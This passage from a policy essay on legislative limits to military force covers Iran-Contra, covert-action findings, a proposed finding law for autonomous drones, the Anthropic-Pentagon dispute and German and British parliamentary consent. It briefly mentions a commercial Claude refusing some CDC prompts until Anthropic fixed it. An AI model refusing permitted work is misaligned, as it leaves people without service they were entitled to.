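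Most of the people who could detect the breach were committing it. When legislators asked in 1985 and 1986, successive national security advisers assured them that the staff was obeying the law. The operation came to light because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986 and captured an American crew member. A month later a Lebanese publication reported the missile sales.

Because the ban carried no criminal penalty, prosecutors relied mainly on charges of lying to Congress and destroying documents. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeals courts reversed both convictions because the men's immunized testimony to Congress had tainted the trials. Prosecutors lost the central conspiracy charge when the administration refused to declassify evidence, and President George H. W. Bush later pardoned several other officials.

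### The signed finding

A covert action is an operation abroad in which the American government means to hide its role. The President authorizes one through a finding, a formal determination that the operation serves the national interest. Even before Iran-Contra, the law required the President to tell Congress about such operations "in a timely fashion", but Reagan didn't report the sales to Iran. In December 1985 he signed a finding that purported to approve a missile shipment that had already taken place, and Poindexter destroyed it a year later.

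An informal agreement also failed. In 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, promised the Senate Intelligence Committee advance notice whenever a covert operation first supplied significant military equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Reagan had signed another finding several months earlier that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran, and nobody had told the committee.

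Congress wrote tighter rules into law in 1991. President Bush had refused to sign a version passed the year before, mainly because it treated any request to a foreign government or private citizen to act covertly for the United States as a covert action in itself, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported. The final text dropped that clause. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now sets these conditions:

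- The President must approve each covert action in a written finding. In an emergency, a record made at the time is enough if a written finding follows within 48 hours.
- A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, apart from that emergency exception, or anything that breaks a statute.
- It must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and state whether outsiders will take part.
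- The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the President may tell only eight congressional leaders.
- The President must also report any significant change to an approved operation.
- No agency may spend money on a covert action until the finding exists, whether or not Congress appropriated the money.

Congress wrote most of these conditions in response to the Iran-Contra affair. The law covers every "department, agency, or entity", so White House staff can no longer claim that it doesn't apply to them, and a retroactive finding has no legal effect.

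Outsiders can't measure how well the law works because the findings are secret. Public information suggests that officials follow the required procedure but can write very broad authorizations. Six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed one that let the CIA capture and detain people it considered terrorist threats. The CIA used it to build a network of secret prisons and tortured detainees there, although the authorization didn't mention interrogation. The law also excludes "traditional" military activities, so it would not cover the 200 radar-hunting drones if the armed forces launched them openly in a war.

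### A limit broken in public

In 2014 Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay unless the defense secretary notified eight committees at least 30 days ahead. On May 31 the Obama administration sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier the Taliban had captured. The secretary's letters to the committees were dated the same day and arrived two days later.

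GAO found in *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) that the Pentagon had broken the law by not giving the required notice of the swap, which cost $988,400 from an Army account. Without that notice, no money was legally available for the swap, so the Pentagon had also breached the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money they don't legally have.

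The Pentagon's lawyers answered that the transfer was lawful with or without notice. They added that requiring notice was unconstitutional in this case because it interfered with the President's power to protect American lives. GAO replied that their reading of the law would make the notice requirement meaningless, and declined to rule on the constitutional question. It could only advise the Pentagon to report its own violation.

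Nobody was punished for the swap. The Antideficiency Act makes knowing and wilful violations a crime, but the Justice Department would have had to bring the charges. A Pentagon spokesman said in The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer* that the Justice Department had agreed that the swap was lawful.

### Which limits held

| Limit | What it covered or required | Named person | Money at stake | Who could detect a breach | What followed |
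|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper-Church (1971) | No ground troops or advisers in Cambodia | None | All funds | Cambodians, reporters | Troops stayed out, bombing continued |
| Bombing cut-off (1973) | No combat in Indochina after August 15 | None | All existing funds | Anyone who saw the aircraft | Bombing stopped, with brief operations in 1975 |
| Boland ban (1984) | No support for the contras without a new vote | None | All funds of agencies in intelligence work | Mainly officials in on the secret | Evaded for two years |
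| Covert-action law (1991) | Written finding and report before a covert action | The President | Any funds of any agency | Committees, agency staff | Mostly secret |
| Guantánamo transfers (2014) | 30 days' notice before a transfer | Defense secretary | $988,400 | Anyone, after the announcement | Broken openly, nobody punished |

The limits on fighting in Indochina held because they banned an activity that outsiders could see in a named place, and because they covered all the money that could have paid for it. Bombing also needs fuel, munitions and crews every day, so cutting off the money stops it quickly. The Bergdahl exchange took less than a day and cost less than a million dollars. When GAO ruled nearly twelve weeks later, Congress had nothing left to withhold.

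The two limits that held named no responsible official, and in 2014 the official whom Congress had named broke the rule. Naming an official can still help establish who knew what. Poindexter testified that he had kept Reagan from knowing that profits from the Iran arms sales went to the contras, and the committees could not settle the question, partly because officials had shredded documents. A signed finding makes it harder for a president to claim ignorance, but it does not punish anyone by itself.

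Five cases can't support a firm rule, and they are not a fair sample. The Congressional Research Service lists seven funding restrictions on military operations that became law between 1971 and 1993, and about twice as many that reached a vote and failed. Those that passed were often ones the President could accept. Congress set its 1994 deadline for leaving Somalia at the date President Clinton had already promised. Nixon accepted the 1973 restriction after American troops had left Vietnam and Watergate had weakened him. The sample may also miss some failures, because an evasion that nobody discovers looks like compliance. The Boland ban might have a better reputation if Nicaraguan soldiers had not shot down a supply plane, which helped expose the evasion.

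### A finding for the radar-hunting drones

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, law professor Ashley Deeks proposed that Congress use the covert-action law as a model for a statute on high-risk AI in national security. At a March 2026 talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said that such a statute could require the President to approve high-risk uses personally, and argued that legislators agree on procedures more easily than on substantive limits.

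For the 200 drones, the statute would forbid any agency to spend money on launching autonomous weapons until the President had signed a finding that stated:

- **Weapon class:** the model of drone, its software version and the types of radar on its target list
- **Area:** the coordinates of the square, 50 kilometres on a side, and any towns or airports the drones must avoid
- **Duration:** 21 days from the first launch, after which the authority lapses
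- **Responsible officer:** the commander, by name, who chooses the hours and the part of the square to search on each day

Suppose the President signs a finding and the armed services committees receive copies before the first launch. On the eighth day, the commander wants the drones to attack ship radars as well. Because that is a significant change, the President has to approve it and tell the committees before anyone loads the new software. If an officer launches drones outside the authorized square on the tenth day, the President can't make that lawful by signing a wider finding on the eleventh.

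The Boland amendments show where the statute would need careful drafting. The Pentagon would already own the drones, so launching them might cost little beyond fuel and a few operators' pay, and officials could claim, as North did, that salaries don't count. The statute should therefore name salaries and equipment the government already holds, as Boland said his ban did. It should also cover contractors and allies who launch drones at American request, since a private company could otherwise do what the Enterprise did.

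The requirement should apply to any launch in which the software may attack a target that no person has selected. How the drones will operate in the attack is a better trigger than what officials intend. Directive 3000.09 relies on intentions in its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and the Reagan administration exploited a test of purpose in 1983.

Breaches would be harder to detect than they were in Cambodia, where a bomber overhead was proof enough. No one could tell from a wrecked radar whether an operator had approved the strike, so Congress would need the launch records, and it shouldn't have to ask for them. In a letter held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), the head of GAO complained that the National Security Council had not supplied documents needed for a review. The statute could require the responsible officer to send the records, along with the drones' settings,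 to the committees and the Pentagon's inspector general within a week of each launch.

### Objections to the model

Secrecy is a reasonable concern, because a leaked finding would show the enemy which radars to move. But the intelligence committees already receive comparable secrets, and officials have used fear of leaks as an excuse before. North and Poindexter cited it to justify hiding the contra operation from Congress and the Secretary of State, although North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about the operation. The more serious problem is that legislators who learn of a bad decision can't discuss it in public. Publishing each finding a year after it expires, with any necessary deletions, would reduce that problem.

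The objection that getting a signature takes time is weaker for drones that will search a square for three weeks, because someone has to plan such an operation. A commander can also get a finding in advance and use it when the radars appear. The statute should still exempt defences that intercept incoming weapons.

Emergency exceptions need firmer limits than the covert-action law provides. If the President gives Congress no prior notice, the law still requires a report only "in a timely fashion". That requirement failed in the Iran affair. Reagan signed his finding in January 1986 and still had not told Congress when the Lebanese report appeared more than nine months later. A drone statute could allow a launch on a spoken order but stop all further spending after 48 hours unless the committees had received the written finding.

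Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the model suits AI. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that notice laws presume separate, identifiable actions, whereas command software may run continuously. Patel also questions whether legislators and their staffs have the expertise to judge what they receive. The first criticism is convincing for targeting software such as Maven, because requiring a finding for each target would be absurd. Drone launches are easier to count, but if every brigade had its own autonomous drones, the President might sign hundreds of findings a month without reading them, or a single one that covered a whole continent.

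Congress could prevent a single sweeping finding by capping the area and duration that one signature may cover. The Iran-Contra committees recommended that findings expire after a year unless the President renewed them, but Congress left this out of the 1991 law. Thirty days would suit autonomous weapons better. To keep the number of signatures manageable, the President could sign only for large areas, long periods or attacks likely to kill people, and the defense secretary could sign for the rest. This would leave the secretary with considerable power, but each decision would still have a named signer and an expiry date.

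A penalty would also have to work without the Justice Department's help. Congress could attach it to money that the Pentagon has not yet spent. If GAO determined that a drone had been launched without a finding, purchases of that class of drone would stop automatically until the committees received a full account. The cutoff would not deter a President who needed the drones for only one day, but it would give the services and their suppliers a reason to insist on the paperwork.

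The executive would probably object that Congress may not control tactics, as it would against a ban on automatic nuclear launch. It has raised constitutional objections even to a duty to give notice, so modest drafting would not prevent a dispute. But under a finding law the President would choose the weapon, the area and the dates. Congress would only require a written record before the money was spent and limit how much each signed finding could cover. The caps on area and duration would be the hardest to defend, because they come closest to directing a campaign. A President who ignored the law could launch the drones already in the arsenal, but would need Congress to pay for replacements.

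## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier tries to set the limit

A President who wants to use software in war needs a company willing to supply it. In early 2026 Anthropic was willing to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for almost anything except lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any limit beyond the law, and when Anthropic kept its conditions, the government tried to exclude it from federal work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

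### Claude in military use

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a trial court ruling. In 2025 they received Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the company's list of uses, which includes intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Press reports say Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and it was later used with Maven in the Iran war. As of April, the Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

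Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance stayed, but only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it, a weakness shared by the Boland ban on aid to the contras.

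### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that similar wording be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous warfare on practical grounds, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough given the consequences of a mistake. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

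The "all lawful uses" clause would have left the Pentagon to decide most of what it was allowed to do with autonomous weapons. No statute permits or forbids these weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, so most of the clause's limits would have come from the law of war.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he threatened, the Pentagon might label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later remarked in the California case that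 invoking the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute.

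The formal determination followed on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei. The morning after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Under the 2023 directive, Michael's office also takes part in the first round of senior review for autonomous weapons. Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its reservations about reliability, would therefore help decide whether a weapon built on Anthropic's model was ready for development.

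### Two designations under two statutes

The Pentagon used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other subversion | A longer list, including to "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
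| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing the company without first giving it notice and a chance to answer.

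The designation failed under section 3252 as well. According to Lawfare, Congress passed that law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. Lin read the law as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also dropped its original claim that the company could disable Claude mid-operation. It argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

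The statute requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and the committees did not ask for more information.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the 2018 law, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can create a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's blog report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. The majority found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had responded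 to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions about AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to be read in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage", which describe deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The majority is right that a well-meaning developer can deny its customer a function. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic arranged a fix. But every AI company shapes its models through training. If that is enough to create the risk, the secretary can find it in any of them, and a company is singled out for refusing a contract term. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range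 of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

The two rulings are compatible. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but Congress gave the appeals court exclusive review of designations under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain despite winning in California.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had become public by early December.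 Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

### The President's reply by contract

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, made the Pentagon's position general policy. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two provisions aimed at suppliers.

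Agencies' contracts must ensure that no company can prevent the use of, disable, degrade or materially modify a national security AI system. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can end a contract for convenience, which does not blame the supplier, or for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can damage its chances of winning other work.

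A rule against remote shutdown is sensible. A commander whose software stops during an air defence battle may lose a ship, and a foreign government could exploit a hidden off switch. But the rule would have changed little in Anthropic's case, because undisputed evidence in California showed that the company had no such switch. Its limits were contract terms, which conflict with the memorandum only if a promise not to use Claude in a certain way counts as a company's power to "prevent use". Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum that way, as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

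The termination rule may discourage companies from raising concerns. Michael's memo treated an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation as evidence of risk. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. A supplier that reads the memo alongside NSPM-11 could reasonably conclude that asking how the military uses its product may be counted as a reason to terminate its contract.

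The current President or a later one could also rescind the memorandum, as easily as it rescinded a Biden memorandum from October 2024.

### Whether a company may set the limit

The administration's strongest argument is that voters did not elect Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and cannot remove him if his terms leave soldiers without a weapon they need. Trump wrote that such decisions belong to the commander in chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best evidence for that charge is Michael's account of a December 4, 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders proposed that officials call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because a commander deciding whether to fire should not have to consult a private company.

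However, the limits themselves are different from a procedure for granting exceptions to them. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions since 2024 without recording any supply-chain concern, and Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular operation. Terms that both sides accept in advance work more like a manufacturer's operating limits than like a veto. Few people would think an engine maker was commanding the air force because it refused to certify an engine above a certain altitude.

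A company's right to refuse a sale is less disputed than the rhetoric suggests. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticizes Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a supplier that stays in mission-critical systems while reserving control over lawful uses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

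The dispute is about what the government may do to a company that says no. Ordinary procurement law already lets an agency drop a supplier, according to Lawfare. A designation adds a public accusation and affects the company's work for other contractors. Before the courts intervened, Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was even harder to reconcile with a right to refuse, because using the Act would have forced the company to provide what it had declined to sell.

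Even if Anthropic had won every point, its limits would have been a poor substitute for public rules. They covered one company's product, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The radar-hunting drones need no language model, so Anthropic's terms would not have applied to them. Amodei's objection was also temporary, since the company could drop it without asking anyone outside once it judged its models reliable enough.

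A supplier's doubts are still useful evidence, because the company that trained a model knows things about its failures that tests may miss. Congress could leave the decision with officials but require them to obtain the developer's written assessment of reliability before approving a weapon, and to record their reasons if they disagree. It could also forbid agencies from penalizing a company for an honest assessment.

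### What Congress left open

A private contract became the place to argue about autonomous weapons because no branch had written a rule in law. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. It set out several options:

- write the requirements of Directive 3000.09 into statute
- require more notifications about autonomous weapons or AI models
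- restrict money for developing or using autonomous weapons, or for particular military uses of AI models

If Congress had written the directive into law, the Pentagon could not have loosened it on its own, but this would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the directive allows autonomous weapons. Notifications would have given legislators more information about how the military used Claude, but the six form letters on the designation suggest that a notice can contain little when nobody follows it up.

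Congress could have barred spending on any weapon that uses a general-purpose AI model to select human targets until testers had shown that it met a stated standard. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, which looked like a refusal of all limits, would then have excluded such weapons from every supplier's contract, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to insist on its own wording. Senators began work on rules in June, with the draft defense bill described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

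### What the courts decided, and for whom

Neither court ruled on who may authorize a machine to kill. Lin decided whether the government had punished speech and whether it had followed a procurement statute, and the appeals judges decided what "manipulate" means in another procurement statute. Anthropic raised the separation of powers, citing the steel seizure case, but only to argue that Trump lacked authority to order agencies to stop using its products. It lost that claim because it had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing.

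Anthropic got a hearing because it had contracts and revenue to lose. It had a seller's interest in autonomous weapons, and its case did nothing to help the families of people killed abroad get their own cases heard.

War also made judges less willing to intervene. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during "an active military conflict". That conflict was the war on Iran. Trump later cited the ceasefire, which came the day before the order, as the end of hostilities.

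Anthropic's lawsuit in California made public information that Congress had not obtained. To defend the designation, the Pentagon had to file the record behind it on the public docket, including Michael's memo and months of his emails with Amodei. Those papers show how the department negotiated over the limits on its own weapons.

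## Germany and the United Kingdom: a parliament that must consent and one that need not

In the United States, Congress usually has to act to stop a use of force. The German government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending soldiers into an armed operation abroad, and a Bundestag committee must approve every large weapons contract. British ministers need neither kind of approval, though they have often asked the House of Commons before going to war. German law comes closest to making a legislature the authorizer, but it was written with soldiers in mind rather than machines.

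### Germany's parliamentary army

In *25 Jahre wehrverfassungsrechtlicher Parlamentsvorbehalt*, Groß recounts that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the government wide freedom in 1994 to join UN and NATO missions but required the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, to each armed one, normally in advance. The ruling followed several lawsuits over German deployments prompted by the wars in Yugoslavia and a famine in Somalia. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not explicitly require this consent, but the Court reasoned that it made the armed forces a "parliamentary army" rather than leaving them to the executive alone.

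According to Hinz (2011), in *Rolle der Parlamente beim Auslandseinsatz von Streitkräften*, the Court probably went against the majority view among scholars. Many welcomed the result but doubted the argument, which relied on a German constitutional tradition since 1918 that they considered weak. Most now justify the rule by a general principle that parliament must make the essential decisions itself.

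The details are in the Bundestag's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the Parliamentary Participation Act. The government has to send its request before the operation begins and state:

- the mission and the area of operations
- the legal basis
- the maximum number of soldiers
- the capabilities of the forces
- the planned duration
- the expected cost and how the government will pay it

The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so legislators who dislike one clause have to bargain with the government before the vote. The Bundestag may also revoke its consent at any time, without the chancellor's agreement.

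A faster procedure exists for minor operations. The request goes to all members, and consent is automatic after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members demand a debate. To qualify, an operation must involve few soldiers, be of evidently minor importance and not amount to taking part in a war. A drone campaign run by six people would meet the first condition however many drones it used, so only the other two could exclude it.

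In an emergency the government may act alone, but it must inform the Bundestag and request consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the operation must end. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2018), describes this arrangement as a later vote combined with the right of recall.

A short operation can go ahead without even the later vote. In February 2011 the German government used military aircraft to fly 132 people out of Libya and never asked the Bundestag for consent. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that this had been an armed deployment, but that the government did not have to seek a vote on an operation that had ended before the Bundestag could consider it. The government only had to report promptly and fully. Autonomous drones could complete an emergency strike in an hour, and the Bundestag would then receive the report too late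 to stop it.

The Bundestag must also consent when Germany helps a NATO ally under attack, although refusing would probably conflict with Germany's treaty duties, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025). If Germany itself comes under armed attack, the Bundestag can declare a "state of defence" with the agreement of the second chamber, the Bundesrat. That declaration authorizes deployments at home and abroad without a separate vote on each. In the war that German planners now worry about most, an attack by Russia, parliament might therefore vote once and have no formal say over later operations.

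### The flights over Turkey

In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft to watch Turkey's airspace. These aircraft carry no weapons but can direct fighters to their targets. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and refused to ask the Bundestag for consent. The opposition Free Democrats (FDP) introduced a motion demanding that the government seek consent. It failed by 274 votes to 303, and the party sued.

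They won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008). The judges held that consent is necessary once there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, even if nobody ever fires. Three parts of the judgment bear on weapons that the judges did not have in mind:

- Courts review the question fully, and the government's own forecast of the danger does not settle it. In doubtful cases they must decide in parliament's favour.
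- "Deployment" is a constitutional concept, so an ordinary statute cannot narrow it. A government with a majority could not exempt drones by amending the Act.
- The government alone decides the "concrete particulars and the extent" of a deployment. The Bundestag decides whether to fight, and the executive largely decides how.

The case also shows that soldiers can be involved in armed operations while using unarmed systems. If guiding fighters from a radar aircraft can involve them, so can running software that picks targets for an ally. German officers who operated a system like Maven for another country's war would have a hard time arguing that they were only handling data.

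The FDP could sue although it was a minority that had just lost a vote, because German law lets a parliamentary group defend the rights of the whole house. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, American legislators in a similar position had no standing. But the German court refused a temporary order in March 2003, the flights ended that April, and the FDP did not win its case until five years later.

### A law that counts soldiers

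Under the Act, a deployment exists if "soldiers of the Bundeswehr", the German armed forces, are involved in armed operations or are likely to be. Read literally, the Act does not apply to a drone that flies abroad while its pilot sits in Germany. The American reading of "hostilities" that requires danger to service members leaves a similar gap.

By 2020, German lawyers broadly agreed that remotely piloted drones flown from Germany by German soldiers needed parliamentary consent, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Geltung des verfassungsrechtlichen Parlamentsvorbehalts für Duldung der US-Drohneneinsätze über die Militärbasis Ramstein* (2020). The Wissenschaftliche Dienste had argued in 2014 that a pilot who gives the order to kill takes part directly in the fighting, and that the ground crew and the aircraft must be assessed as a unit. They also rejected the idea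 that consent is required only because soldiers are at risk, since parliament shares political responsibility for what the forces do abroad, especially when an operation is controversial or legally doubtful.

American drone pilots have used the Ramstein air base in Germany to relay their signals to the Middle East. The same paper concluded that the German government needs no parliamentary vote to tolerate this, because no German soldier flies the drones or passes on the signal, and toleration does not count as a deployment.

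The 200 radar-hunting drones would probably need consent too if German soldiers launched them. Whoever sets the box and the hours is as involved in the attack as a pilot is. The harder cases are those in which no German soldier does anything at the moment of attack:

- Soldiers install drones on an ally's territory in peacetime and set them to launch when a sensor detects an attack. The Act exempts "preparatory measures", and months may pass before the drones fire.
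- A contractor's staff launch the drones on the government's behalf.
- Germany supplies the drones and their software, and an ally launches them.

The 2008 judgment helps with the first case. Soldiers who install a weapon that will fire by itself have fairly concrete grounds to expect armed conflict, so a court that resolves doubts in parliament's favour might require a vote before installation. The other two cases look more like Ramstein.

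The answer also depends on why parliament's consent is essential, which German scholars still dispute. Groß writes that some cite the danger to soldiers' lives and others the risk of a counterattack on the country. A third view concerns the duties that international criminal law places on individual soldiers. If danger to soldiers is the reason, the case for consent weakens as machines replace them, but a counterattack is just as likely whether a person or a program chose the target. The Constitutional Court's 2009 ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty favours a broad answer, since it mentioned the rights of soldiers and of other people affected by military action, as well as the danger of deep entanglements.

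*Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes* (Bald, Barandat, Brzoska and colleagues, 2014), a statement by a commission at a Hamburg peace research institute, warned that armed drones and "cyberwar" could open gaps in parliament's role and urged legislators to amend the Act to close them in advance. The Bundestag has not done so. A government bill of 2016, which lapsed, went the other way by listing kinds of mission in which armed involvement was normally not to be expected. Groß objected that such a list would leave the government as gatekeeper and the Bundestag with the burden of proving that a vote was necessary. A list of exempt autonomous weapons would be open to the same objection.

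The Act is harder to apply to cyber operations, because a soldier may damage another country without using anything that looks like a weapon. The international lawyer Michael Bothe told the Bundestag that a cyberattack counts as an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of weapons, which depends mainly on the physical damage. Destroying a power station's turbines would qualify, for example, but copying its files would not. However, this test comes from international law, and the Constitutional Court has held that the need for consent does not depend directly on an operation's basis in international law. In 2015 German military hackers reportedly broke into an Afghan mobile phone network to help find a kidnapped aid worker, an operation the public learned of from the press a year later.

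Even when the Act applies, the form that the government fills in caps the number of soldiers but not the number of weapons, so a mandate for fifty soldiers would allow 200 drones or 20,000. The line on "capabilities" is the natural place to declare autonomous weapons, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail it needs. Requiring the number of such weapons, the kinds of target and the limits on area and time would be a small change. Because the Court left the conduct of operations to the government, the Bundestag would have a stronger legal case for requiring this information than for setting those numbers, targets and limits itself.

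### The committee that approves the contracts

Before any deployment, the Bundestag also has a say in whether individual weapons are fielded. By long-standing practice, the defence ministry must submit contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee and may not sign them without its approval. Congress also funds particular weapons, but its committees do not normally vote on each contract.

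The clearest use of this power concerned the Heron TP, an Israeli drone. In June 2018 the committee approved a lease of five for about €900 million, but without weapons, because the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior partner in the governing coalition, wanted a public debate before arming them. In a report on that debate, the defence ministry tried to meet the SPD's concerns by stressing that trained soldiers in the area of operations would control the aircraft at all times and could abort an attack (BMVg 2020). It concluded that the drones were not lethal autonomous weapons.

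At a Bundestag hearing, experts disagreed about the likely effects of arming drones. A Max-Planck-Institut advised that explosive weapons would probably be used more often, because troops would wait less time for armed drones than for existing air support. It also expected new uses, such as shows of force that put no soldier at risk. Supporters replied that patrols under fire needed that help. In December 2020 the SPD's leaders in parliament decided that the debate had not gone far enough, and the plan to arm drones stalled.

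The next coalition, also led by the SPD, accepted armed drones in its 2021 agreement but rejected targeted killings outside the law. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the committee approved about €150 million for 140 missiles. German troops had left Afghanistan the previous summer, before armed drones could give them the protection that supporters expected.

The committee approved loitering munitions much faster. After trials in 2025, it voted in February 2026 for the first large orders, from the German start-ups Helsing and Stark. Press reports put the initial contracts at about €270 million each, mainly to equip a new German brigade in Lithuania. The ministry had wanted options worth more than €4 billion, but legislators reportedly capped them at €1 billion for each company. Much of the public argument was about the price and the American investor Peter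 Thiel's stake in Stark. Autonomy was discussed less, as both companies say that a person approves each attack.

A later software update could remove that person and might cost far less than €25 million, so a threshold based on price could miss it. The committee could fix this by requiring, as a condition of its approval, that any such update come back to it first.

German policy offers less protection than it seems to. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control, a much narrower category than the Pentagon's. A government could argue that the radar-hunting drones remain under human control because a commander sets the area and hours in which they operate.

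### Britain's convention

British ministers send forces to war under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that the government now exercises without a statute. Parliament controls funding and can bring down a government, but no law requires a parliamentary vote before military action begins.

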